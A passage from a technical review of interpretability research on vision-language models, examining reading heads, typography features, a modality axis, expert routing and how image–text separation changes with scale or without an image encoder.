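| InternVL3.5-4B, none | – | 78.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, one at layer 2 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, five at layers 19–22 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

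Removing reading from Qwen3-VL-4B did little damage to other visual tasks. Steinberg and Gal even suggest that reading interferes with counting, but their tables give different counting results for some of the same interventions, so the improvement in counting is uncertain. In InternVL, removing the text direction at layer 2 damaged everything, but removing it at layers 19 to 22 reduced reading accuracy even more and left nearly all other performance intact (last row). The later result contradicts their conclusion that InternVL's design ties reading to general vision. Text and other visual content seem to be entangled early in the model and separable later.

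This separation is between reading and other visual abilities. Steinberg and Gal removed the directions at text positions too, so they may have damaged copying in general. They didn't test whether the models could still copy a word from the prompt.

### Font, case and handwriting

Painting over a word removes both its spelling and its appearance, so the directions Steinberg and Gal found can't separate the two. Baek and colleagues offer a hint that OCR heads depend on shape. The characters "1" and "i" shared four of their five strongest heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. But two of these heads appear in both groups, so those two may be strong for most characters. Comparing characters that look different would show how much of the overlap comes from shape.

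Most of the other evidence about typography comes from models' answers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, rendered text in 26 fonts and asked 15 models multiple-choice questions with four options. Two models were close to chance on everything, even colour. The others scored as follows:

| Property | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour | 89–100 |
| Font family | 35–81 |
| Size | 32–52 |
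| Regular, bold, italic or bold italic | 26–34 |

Larger models did not do consistently better. *Texture or Semantics?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier test with 15 fonts, also found that worked examples and step-by-step prompts helped little. In the harder half of that test, the text spells the name of a different font, and models tend to answer with the name they read. This resembles CLIP's mistake with the apple, except that here the written word overrides the look of the letters.

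Low scores don't show that the information is missing from the image tokens. After training on 3,000 artificial examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 44% to 66% on size and from 35% to 46% on font family. Zhou and colleagues infer that the image encoder already computed these features and that the model hadn't been trained to report them. This is plausible for size and font family, but the researchers didn't probe the encoder, and training could also have taught the model to compute new features.

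Accuracy on bold and italic hardly changed with training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' inability to compare a letter's strokes with the normal thickness for its font. But the models whose errors they examined answered "regular" for 67 to 80% of all samples. This preference could hide information the model has, as Fu and colleagues found for other visual details. A linear probe for bold type on the encoder's output would distinguish the two explanations.

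None of these studies isolated an internal feature for font, letter case, or handwriting. A model may well have such features, because it has to recognize the same word in many forms and could do so by recording the form separately from the word, though it could also discard the form.

### What would decide the question

To test whether a model has separate attention heads for reading text in images, a researcher could give it the same words as text and as pictures, and score each head in both cases on whether it attends to the exact word or character the model is writing. The researcher could then disable the heads that pass only for pictures and test the model on transcribing a printed word, copying a word from the prompt, and naming an object in a photograph. If only transcription got worse, those heads would be specific to reading. If naming also got worse, they would be general heads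 for putting images into words. The experiment should include both Qwen and InternVL models because they have given different results so far.

Testing for a typography feature requires images in which the word and its form vary independently, such as "bread" and "river", each both printed and handwritten. Subtracting the model's states for printed "bread" from those for handwritten "bread" removes the word and leaves a direction that represents the difference in form. If adding this direction to the states for printed "river" made the model describe the word as handwritten but still read it as "river", the model would have a feature for handwriting that is separate from the word. The researcher could then check whether the direction is also active when the model reads the sentence "the note is handwritten" as text. If it isn't, and no direction derived from text has the same effect on the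 image tokens, the feature would be specific to images, even though images and text share a representation of the word itself.

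## Do models use a signal that marks where an input came from?

A vision-language model sometimes has to distinguish a word printed in a photograph from a word in the user's message. If someone asks, "Does the sign say 'exit' or 'entrance'?", the answer depends only on the word in the picture. The model could tell the two apart by their position in the sequence, or by the special tokens that many models place around an image. It could also use the image tokens' vectors, if they contain some mark of their origin.

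### One axis is enough to tell images from text

The modality axis at a layer is the direction from the mean image vector to the mean text vector:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} \rVert}$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ gives the position of a state $h$ along this axis. Text states lie further along it than image states on average, by exactly the distance between the two means. If the means differ at all, some threshold on this position separates the two modalities better than chance. How well it separates them depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread within each modality. If the positions in each modality follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of tokens when the means are $s$ apart, but only 2.3% when they are $4s$ apart.

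The means can differ even if the model doesn't use the difference. That difference may come from a constant offset added by the connector, like the constant single-modality entries in CLIP, or from the nearly identical tokens that LLaVA-1.5 produces for every picture. A later layer uses the axis only if its weights respond to $h \cdot v$, and a successful probe doesn't show that they do.

To test for use, a researcher can remove a state's projection onto the axis, as Naghashyar and colleagues did with their spatial features. Here a strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove:

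$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the projection. For example, if the axis is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Because the two means differ only along $v$, removing the projection also makes them equal. Other traces of origin can remain, for instance if image states are more widely spread than text states.

### Removing the axis from tasks without images

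Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied whether training on images changes how a model reasons about words. They removed the modality axis from ten multimodal configurations while the models solved text-only tasks. In one task, the model reads a series of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. In a control task, it evaluates a logical expression such as "not True or False".

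In Chameleon-7B, which represents images and text with tokens from one shared vocabulary, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised boolean logic accuracy by 5.6 points. The table shows the accuracy changes for this model and three others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the spatial task is about coloured objects and the control task is about who is telling the truth.

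| Model | Layers | Spatial task | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | −27.6 | +5.6 |
| Liquid | 27 | −12.8 | +8.8 |
| Emu3 (half the projection removed) | 0–7 | −41.6 | −20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0–8 | −28.7 | +1.3 |

In Chameleon-7B, removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect than removing the modality axis. That control is weak on its own, because removing a random direction may change each state much less than removing the axis does. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescaled 20 random directions so that each removed as much from every token as the axis did. Over the first eight layers, removing the axis lowered the navigation score by 15.2 points more than the boolean logic score. For the rescaled random directions, the difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The direction clearly matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain,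 since another run with the same layers and axis gave a difference of 32.0 points.

The navigation scores are also hard to interpret. Chameleon-7B started at 42.0% on yes-or-no questions, below the score expected from guessing, and fell to 14.4%. Emu3 fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had lost only its spatial ability could still guess "yes" or "no" and get about half right, so some of the loss must come from missing or systematically wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Chameleon-7B and base their strongest claims on other tests.

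In the best of those tests, a model must imagine a described scene from another viewpoint and choose among four answers. Removing the axis lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier version and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both Qwen3-VL models that took this test still gave complete answers almost every time, and removing random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 points. The effect on navigation was less consistent in this family. Performance hardly changed in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Qwen3-VL-32B it rose by 39.3 points in one set of runs and fell from 70.7% to 57.3% in another.

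### Did training on images create the effect?

Zhang and colleagues also removed Chameleon-7B's axis from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design. Navigation accuracy fell by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon, and they conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch, not from LLaMA's weights. Separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system, so Chameleon's axis is in effect a random direction inside LLaMA. We would expect a similarly small drop even if LLaMA had a similar axis of its own.

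The comparison within the Qwen family is better, because Qwen2.5-VL was built on the Qwen2.5 language models. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's modality axis from Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, reduced spatial reasoning performance by 18.5 points more than the control did. In this family, the axis therefore mattered before the model had processed any images. Zhang and colleagues say that multimodal training amplified it.

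Removing a modality axis also selectively damaged navigation in Chameleon-30B, but seven earlier attempts to find a direction with this effect had failed, including several that estimated the axis from the embedding table or from random image tokens. For the successful attempt, the researchers passed 50 photographs through the model's own image tokenizer, together with text, and estimated the axis from the resulting states. Removing this axis from layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0%, while boolean logic accuracy barely changed, from 55.6% to 55.2%.

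The new axis was nearly perpendicular to the one from the embedding table, so the earlier attempts tested a different direction. Finding no effect along one estimate of the axis therefore doesn't show that the model ignores modality. A model may also have more than one modality axis. In Chameleon-7B, the two kinds of estimate had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 at layer 5, yet removing either one damaged navigation.

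### Two image pathways, two axes

BAGEL and Janus-Pro use different image vectors for generating images and for answering questions about them, so each model has one modality axis for generation and another for understanding. In BAGEL, removing the generation axis from the late layers lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on control tasks. Removing the understanding axis lowered scores on the control tasks more, by 10.9 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. Probes could still read spatial information in the understanding pathway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images compresses spatial structure into one direction, while the understanding pathway spreads it over many.

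However, the generation axis is not specific to spatial tasks. Removing it at the same strength lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. In Janus-Pro, the difference between spatial and control tasks was only 8.0 points. The contrast between pathways was also weak in that model. In a run covering 27 tasks, navigation scores fell by 28.7 points without the generation axis and by 24.0 without the understanding axis.

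At Janus-Pro's input, the modality axis mostly reflected a trivial difference in length, because the average image vector in the model's understanding pathway was about eight times as long as the average text vector. Removing half the projection onto this axis made the model answer "Yes" to navigation questions regardless of their content, which raised its accuracy on them to 98.4%. The same change lowered its accuracy on boolean logic to zero.

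### Is it a marker of origin at all?

Every input token in these tasks came from text, so a marker of origin would have the same value at each one. There is no obvious reason why navigation would need that value more than logic does. The selective damage suggests that text states vary along the axis and that spatial tasks depend on this variation. The Qwen2.5-7B result supports this, since that model was trained only on text and has no images to mark.

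A difference between means can easily mix origin with content. Suppose each state is an offset $o$, which depends only on the modality, plus features with directions $d_k$ and average strengths $\bar z_k$. Then

$$\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} = (o_{\text{text}} - o_{\text{image}}) + \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{\,\text{text}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{image}}\right) d_k$$

If a layout feature has an average strength of 0.5 on image tokens and 0.1 on text tokens, the text mean minus the image mean contains −0.4 times the feature's direction. The axis defined by this difference separates images from text but also includes layout, so removing it from a text-only task removes part of the layout feature.

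In Qwen3-VL-8B, at least, the axis depends little on what the images show. An axis estimated from random pixels and one estimated from photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.999 at layer 8. Any content in the axis must therefore come from the text or from something all images share, such as the arrangement of tokens in a grid.

Removing the whole projection also can't separate a marker from content. For text tokens, $h \cdot v$ consists of an average $m$ and a variation from token to token. A marker would correspond to the average, and spatial content to the variation. In BAGEL, most of what the intervention removes is the average: the generation axis holds 47 to 58% of the squared length of the late-layer states, but only 0.4 to 3.2% once the average state has been subtracted. A better intervention would remove only the variation:

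$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v - m)\,v$$

If navigation still failed, that would mean the model needs the content along the axis. Unharmed navigation would mean the model only needs text states to stay in their usual place, which is closer to what a marker does.

Zhang and colleagues favour variation along the axis as the explanation, because adding the same amount along it to every token didn't reliably improve accuracy. But they made those additions in intact models, where a marker would already have its normal value. They also removed the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B and then added a fixed amount back along it at layer 6, which restored 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. Doing the same along random directions restored 6.8 points on average, so this result provides little evidence about this axis in particular.

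A direct test for a marker needs images. A researcher could show the model a sign that reads "exit", write "entrance" in the message, and ask which word is in the picture. The researcher would then shift the sign's image tokens along the axis to where text usually lies, and the tokens for "entrance" to where images usually lie. If the model now answered "entrance" but could still read both words, it would be using the axis to track which word came from the picture. Shifting the tokens equally far in random directions would show whether the confusion was specific to the axis. An unchanged answer would be less informative, because the model could still rely on position or on the special tokens around the image.

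### Early image states in late layers

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the signal is how fully processed a token already is. The paper argues that image tokens enter the language model with most of their meaning in place, while words acquire theirs over many layers. The model therefore processes the text first and uses the image late.

Their main experiment used PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and turns a picture into 1,024 image tokens. They saved the states of these tokens at layers 2 to 4, put them in place of the states at layers 15 to 17, and did the same for text. To see how much this changed the output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $p$ of the next token and the new probabilities $q$:

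$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence, which is 0 when the output doesn't change, averaged 0.20 for images and 34.23 for text. It was also much higher for text than for images in Qwen2-VL-2B (11.36 and 0.01) and PaliGemma2-10B (40.89 and 0.28).

The experiments used only 100 to 200 samples and one question, about the number of objects in the picture. The contrast is too large to be due to chance, but the experimental design can explain it. The text positions included the one from which the model predicts its answer. Overwriting that position near the end of the network with an early state discards nearly everything the model has computed, regardless of the tokens' modality. Image tokens can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, and by layer 15 few layers remain. A fairer comparison would put a written description in the prompt, patch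 only the description, and leave the question and the answer position unchanged.

The low value for images also has two possible explanations. The image states may change little between early and late layers, or the model may no longer be using them. In LLaVA-NeXT, setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected how well descriptions read, so even a drastic change near the end of a network can have little effect on the output. Shanbhag and colleagues also measured the similarity of image tokens from one layer to the next, which was high at first and fell to about 0.91 by layer 15. But small changes add up, and five rotations of that size in unrelated directions would leave a similarity of only $0.91^5$, or about 0.62.

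One result from PaliGemma2-10B fits poorly with the claim that text needs the full depth of the network. Moving text states from layers 2 to 6 into layers 38 to 41 lowered the correct answer's score by 16.70 logits, but moving states from layers 18 to 22 lowered it by only 0.21.

### Replacing image tokens with words

Another experiment by Shanbhag and colleagues comes closer to testing whether models respond to modality. They picked eight meaningful words from each caption, found the image token closest to each word at the input, and replaced that token with the word's embedding. Attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers of all three models. They argue that the replacement preserved the meaning, so the models must have been responding to the token's modality.

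The meaning may have changed, because the closest image token can still be far from a word embedding. The match can be close to arbitrary, as it apparently was in the Qwen2.5 model that Kim and colleagues examined. The inserted word also comes from the caption. If the prompt included the caption too, as in the format the paper describes, attention heads that attend to earlier copies of a word would attend to the new token just because it is a copy.

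Vector norm is another possible cause, since image tokens usually have larger norms than word embeddings. Models of this kind normalise a state before computing attention, so norm alone should matter little in the first layer. But over the following layers, the inserted word's smaller norm would let its direction change faster than that of the image tokens around it, and it might soon resemble ordinary text. Shanbhag and colleagues report no control for norm. They could have rescaled each word embedding to the norm of the image token it replaced, and inserted words that appear nowhere in the prompt. They could also have kept the image token and shifted it along the modality axis. If that shift alone attracted more attention, the result would be much better evidence that the model responds to a mark of origin.

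### Experts that prefer images

Mixture-of-experts models have a component that visibly sorts tokens. In each layer, several feed-forward networks, called experts, work side by side, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In the simplest case, the router gives expert $e$ the score $r_e \cdot h$, where $r_e$ is a learned vector. The average difference between the scores of text and image tokens is then

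$$r_e \cdot (\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}) = \lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} \rVert \; (r_e \cdot v)$$

If an expert's router vector points partly along the modality axis, the expert will tend to receive tokens from one modality, even if the router gets no labels identifying image tokens.

Some models use an explicit modality signal. In *MoST* (2026), a model for speech and text, each token comes with an indicator of its modality, and the router uses it to choose among experts reserved for that modality. Experts can also specialize by modality without an explicit signal during training. *MoTE* (2025) found experts with clear preferences for images or text, in much the same pattern across tasks, and the survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) gives Aria as another example. Specialization was clearest in early layers in *Scaling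 Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), but in both the first and last layers in *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025).

In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B received tokens from equal samples of images and text. The experts fell into two broad groups. Text made up at most 5% of the tokens received by 462 experts, and 60 to 65% of those received by another 433. Gemma-4's experts also formed two groups, but Kimi-VL's were closer to forming one.

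The router evidently responds to more than an input's origin, since a router that used only a marker of origin would send every image token to the same experts. Marsili and colleagues found that pictures of related things, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, tend to share experts even when they look different. Across all pairs of 200 object classes, the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap.

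Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, provide better evidence on whether the router responds to a marker or to different statistics. They call an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image tokens is more than ten times its share of text tokens, and if it receives more image tokens than it would under even routing. In Qwen3-VL, 11.8% of experts are vision-exclusive, compared with 8.7% in Kimi-VL and 3.2% in Gemma-4. They then gave the models ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) as ordinary text. The routers sent these tokens to the vision-exclusive experts at 0.8 to 1.2 times the even rate, far more often than they sent captions of the same objects. Shuffling the characters destroyed the picture but did not change the routing.

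ASCII art entered as text was not routed like other text, so a marker of origin can't be the only thing controlling the routing. The router seems to respond to strings that are unlike normal language, whether or not they depict anything. A marker may still have some influence, because the same ASCII art shown as an image went to the vision-exclusive experts more often than the text version did, and about as often as photographs did. But an image encoder also produces vectors with different statistics from word embeddings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of origin.

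Much of the specialisation may come from a training rule unrelated to vision. Developers push routers to use all experts about equally, and Kimi-VL does this by adding a learned correction to each expert's score. When Ge and colleagues removed the correction, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and no test score changed by more than 5 points. They suggest that image tokens, which greatly outnumber text tokens, spread to experts seldom needed for text because this is the easiest way to balance the load.

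The models also hardly depend on their vision-exclusive experts. Sending tokens to other experts instead lowered Qwen3-VL's average score on five visual tests by 0.8 points, while removing random experts lowered it by 2.4. Switching off every expert at image positions lowered scores by only 3.0 points in Qwen3-VL and 2.0 in Kimi-VL, compared with 45 and 37 at text positions. Gemma-4 lost 25.5 points with all its experts off at image positions, but only 1.0 point with just its vision-exclusive experts removed. Reading text in pictures was the only ability that needed experts at image positions in all three models, but it didn't depend on the vision-exclusive ones either. Qwen3-VL scored 83.9% on reading text in photographs without them and 83.3% with them.

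## Does the separation shrink with scale, or when the image encoder is removed?

Larger vision-language models answer questions about images better, but the separation between images and text inside them does not necessarily shrink. The answer depends on whether separation means the distance between image and text vectors, the share of features that respond to only one modality, or the accuracy gap between the image and text versions of a task.

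These quantities can change independently. Suppose every image token contains the same large constant vector but otherwise uses the same features as text. The distance would be large, but almost no features would be single-modality, and the accuracy gap would be zero if later layers ignored the constant. Another model might have identical average image and text vectors but use separate image and text features for every concept. An accuracy gap can also shrink just because a larger language model is better at guessing what a picture shows from the rest of the question.

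| Explanation of the separation | Distance | Share of single-modality features | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from how models are built | Depends on encoder, connector and loss, not on size | Also depends on how the model is built | None needed, since the leftover differences are harmless |
| Images carry information that captions leave out | Persists while captions stay brief | Persists, and may rise if larger models keep more detail | Small if the text contains everything the question needs |
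| Image tokens are closer to language than they appear | Small at every size when compared with words in context | Mostly halves of split concepts, at every size | Small where image tokens are readable |

The explanations disagree most about distance and features. Most of the evidence from models of different sizes is about accuracy.

### Accuracy with pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) takes multiple-choice questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU and replaces words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with generated pictures. Its 1,516 questions contain an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points.

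For open models without special training in reasoning, a linear fit puts the accuracy gap "only 2.8%" smaller for each tenfold increase in estimated training compute. This figure is in percentage points, since the paper also writes a gap of 0.042 as 4.2%. At that rate, closing the average gap of 25.5 points in non-reasoning models would take about nine tenfold increases, or a billion times as much compute. Compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.253).

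But the gap in points is misleading for small models, whose text accuracy is already close to chance. Guessing among four answers scores 25%, so the last column of the table divides each gap by the model's text accuracy minus 25 points.

| Model | Text (%) | With pictures (%) | Gap (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 87% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.8 | 51.1 | 27.6 | 51% |
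| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 68.5 | 25.8 | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 55.5 | 34.6 | 20.9 | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.4 | 48.1 | 22.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 90.0 | 72.6 | 17.4 | 27% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 40.9 | 24.7 | 16.2 | All |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 89% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 90.9 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 69% |

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B has the smallest gap in its family only because its accuracy with pictures is no better than guessing. By the measure in the last column, larger models lose less in every family, including the four that the table leaves out. Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided the gap by text accuracy, with this relative gap falling 7.9 points for each tenfold increase in compute (R² = 0.811). They call the improvement marginal, but scale does help models retain accuracy when pictures replace words.

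Much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of working out which concept a picture stands for, rather than from the distance between image tokens and text. In one control, Hua and colleagues replaced each picture with an image of the printed word. InternVL3-78B lost 7.0 points with printed words and another 18.8 with natural pictures. In seven of nine models, most of the loss came from natural pictures. Printed words also enter the model as image tokens, so if the distance from text were the main problem, they should have caused about as large a loss.

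The two exceptions, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, had already fallen most of the way to chance with printed words. Within the InternVL3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model lost 20.5 points with printed words and the 78-billion-parameter model lost 7.0. This suggests that the larger model reads much better, though the comparison covers only two models.

The pictures account for some of the gap. Two people choosing the intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time, so even a model that treated images and text identically might lose some accuracy. Using pictures from the web instead of generated ones lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, which is more than the effect associated with ten times more compute.

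Training made a larger difference than size in some comparisons. The gap was 18.4 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 10.9 for the version trained to reason before answering, and 19.9 for Qwen3-VL-32B without that training. Hua and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 additional examples in which pictures replaced some of the words. Its gap was 16.7 points, compared with 23.2 without those examples and 26.8 when the same examples contained only text. This fits the first view's emphasis on training, but Hua and colleagues didn't measure whether the image tokens had moved closer to text.

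### Accuracy with a description in place of the picture

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions that a person can't answer without the picture. A model first answers from the picture and the question. It then describes the picture and answers again from its description alone. The integration gap is the second accuracy minus the first, so a positive value means the model was more accurate with its description than with the picture.

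In chemistry, InternVL3-1B scored 33.6% from pictures and 43.5% from its own descriptions, a gap of 9.9 points. InternVL3-78B scored 62.4% and 68.9%, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap also fell in Qwen2.5-VL, from 9.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 5.6 at 72 billion. All 15 open models scored higher from their own descriptions, but the gap was below 1 point in the three closed models.

A second measure hardly changed with model size in chemistry. Kukreja and colleagues labelled the pictures by hand, then subtracted each model's accuracy when it used its own descriptions from its accuracy when it used the labels. The difference was 5.6 points for InternVL3-1B and 5.7 for InternVL3-78B. They conclude that the image encoder largely limits perception, so a larger language model doesn't help. But as with TokenSwap, the result depends on the measure. As a share of accuracy with the labels, the difference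 fell from 11% to 8%. In biology, it also fell in points, from 5.5 to 4.3.

Surprisingly, models do better from a description than from the picture itself, even though the description can't contain more information about the picture. The extra reasoning steps that writing a description allows don't seem to fully explain this. When Kukreja and colleagues asked InternVL3-78B to reason step by step from the picture, it scored only 64.7%, compared with 68.9% from its description alone. When they gave it both the description and the picture, it scored 63.6%.

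So the picture hurt performance even when the model already had a useful description. Adding blank white pictures to Hua and colleagues' text questions changed this model's accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the mere presence of image tokens probably isn't the cause. Kukreja and colleagues blame the connector and the attention between image and text, but their experiment doesn't test either. It also doesn't show whether the distance between image and text vectors plays a part. The result is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that their models had the necessary visual details but used them poorly.

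### Distance in larger models

Shukor and Cord's distance measurements covered language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) systematically compared model sizes for CLIP in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on the same 10.9 million image–text pairs, and measured the distance between the average image and the average caption.

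The paper's text and figure caption describe the result differently. According to the text, the distance "decreases roughly monotonically as either encoder is scaled up", with a small rise for the two largest image encoders when the text encoder is also very large. The caption describes a U-shaped curve as the text encoder grows, which is more pronounced for larger image encoders. Both descriptions include a fall and, in some models, a later rise, but they differ on how important the rise is. The paper doesn't list the distances as numbers.

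Larger text encoders also tended to move matching images and captions further apart, even where the averages came closer together. This is possible because the average squared distance between an image $x_i$ and its caption $y_i$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_x - \mu_y \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (x_i - \mu_x) - (y_i - \mu_y) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average image and the average caption. If the distance between them falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the first part falls from 0.64 to 0.36. But if the second part rises from 0.20 to 0.70, the total still rises from 0.84 to 1.06.

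Char and colleagues found that larger text encoders spread both images and captions more evenly over the sphere on which CLIP's vectors lie. Vectors that point in many directions largely cancel out when averaged, so the average image vector and the average caption vector both move towards the centre of the sphere, and so closer together. The modality gap can therefore shrink without any caption becoming more similar to its image. Studies of the gap in larger language models should also measure the distance between matching images and texts.

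Zhang, Shao and colleagues (*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) studied models of up to 72 billion parameters, but compared separately trained image and language models. Their measure uses a search that starts from one of 1,024 captioned pictures. The search finds the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption in a language model, then takes the pictures that belong to those ten captions and finds their nearest neighbours in an image model. It succeeds if the original picture is among these neighbours. A second search does the same but starts in the image model.

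Searches succeeded 57.7% of the time when they started in the language model and 56.6% when they started in the image model. The difference showed no trend with model size. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that image models converge towards the structure of language, although their simulations show that tighter clusters in one model alone can produce such a difference.

This result is weak evidence about whether the separation shrinks. Separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the distance between their vectors cannot be measured. Both success rates could also rise from 57% to 80% as models grow while the difference between them stayed at 1 point. The constant difference is therefore compatible with images and text becoming more alike, less alike or neither.

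Earlier results from larger vision-language models don't show whether the separation shrinks with scale either. LatentLens labelled fewer image tokens in two models with more than 30 billion parameters than in three 7-billion-parameter models, but the larger models also differed in their image encoders and training. Removing the modality axis had a larger effect in Qwen3-VL-32B than in the 8B version, but that effect measures how much the model depends on the axis, not how far apart images and text are.

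### Counting features at several sizes

None of these four studies counts single-modality features. The counts of neurons and dictionary entries in earlier sections come mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those earlier studies also each used their own definition, so combining the counts wouldn't show a trend.

A suitable experiment would train several vision-language models that differ only in the size of the language model. They would use the same image encoder, connector design and training data, and their language models would come from one family. Existing model families would take less compute to study, but their members may differ in more than size.

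A dictionary's size affects how many concepts it splits, so the researcher should train dictionaries of several sizes for each model and compare the models using dictionaries with the same reconstruction error.

The choice of layer also matters, because layer 12 may be near the end of one model and near the beginning of another. A comparable layer in each model would be the last one where zeroing the image tokens clearly lowers accuracy on small visual details.

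The sample also has to be much larger than in *Line of Sight*. With 400 graded entries per model and a true share of around 40%, the typical error in the difference between two models would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points would be fairly easy to detect.

The results should include the number of image-only features as well as their share. Suppose a small model has 10,000 features, of which 2,000 are image-only, and a larger model has the same 10,000 plus another 10,000 for words. The share falls from 20% to 10%, although the image-only features have not changed.

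If the image-only features are left over from how the model was built, replacing the image encoder should change their number more than enlarging the language model does. If they represent visual details that captions leave out, training on fuller captions should reduce their number at every model size, because more of them would gain a text counterpart. If they are mostly the image halves of concepts the model has split into separate image and text features, a search should find matching text features for most of them in both small and large models.

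### Models without a pretrained image encoder

Removing the image encoder is a more direct test of the first view than changing the model's size. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that accept text, images and sound without pretrained encoders. Gemma-4 12B, from Google, has 48 layers. It uses a single matrix to turn each square of 48 × 48 pixels into a token, and another matrix to do the same for each 40 milliseconds of sound. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, has 42 layers. It processes each square of 40 × 40 pixels with a small four-layer network and uses a matrix for sound.

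In both models, unlike in LLaVA, an image token enters the language model with information only from its own square of the image. But images, sound and words still enter through different components, so these models don't have the single embedding table that Li and colleagues assumed in their lemma.

Harwath and colleagues suspected that the early layers take over the job of an encoder. If so, image and sound tokens should at first be nearly independent of what else is in the input. To test this, they processed the same picture or recording in different contexts and compared its states using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, this is

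$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ contain the states in the two contexts, each with its average subtracted, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the states have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

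The sound experiment used 1,000 speech recordings, each paired with an unrelated text and a plain black-to-white gradient image. Other versions replaced the text with an instruction to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion, the gradient with a photograph, or both. The image experiment used 797 photographs, each shown without a caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones. In Gemma-4, the text came before the image, so it could have influenced the image tokens.

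| Model and input | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, sound | Well above 0.9 up to layer 12 | Gradual fall |
| Gemma-4 12B, images | Close to 1 up to layer 12 | Rapid fall |
| Inkling-Small, sound | Very high | Very high, except for a small dip at layer 14 and a large drop at the last layer |
| Inkling-Small, images | Almost unchanged up to layer 10 | Slightly affected by context |

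These values may overstate the stability. CKA subtracts the average state in each context, so it can't detect a vector that an instruction adds equally to every sound token. For the wrong captions, Harwath and colleagues also averaged the image states over 60 captions, which removes much of what any single caption contributed. The comparison with the right caption isn't affected by this averaging.

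### Processing each modality separately

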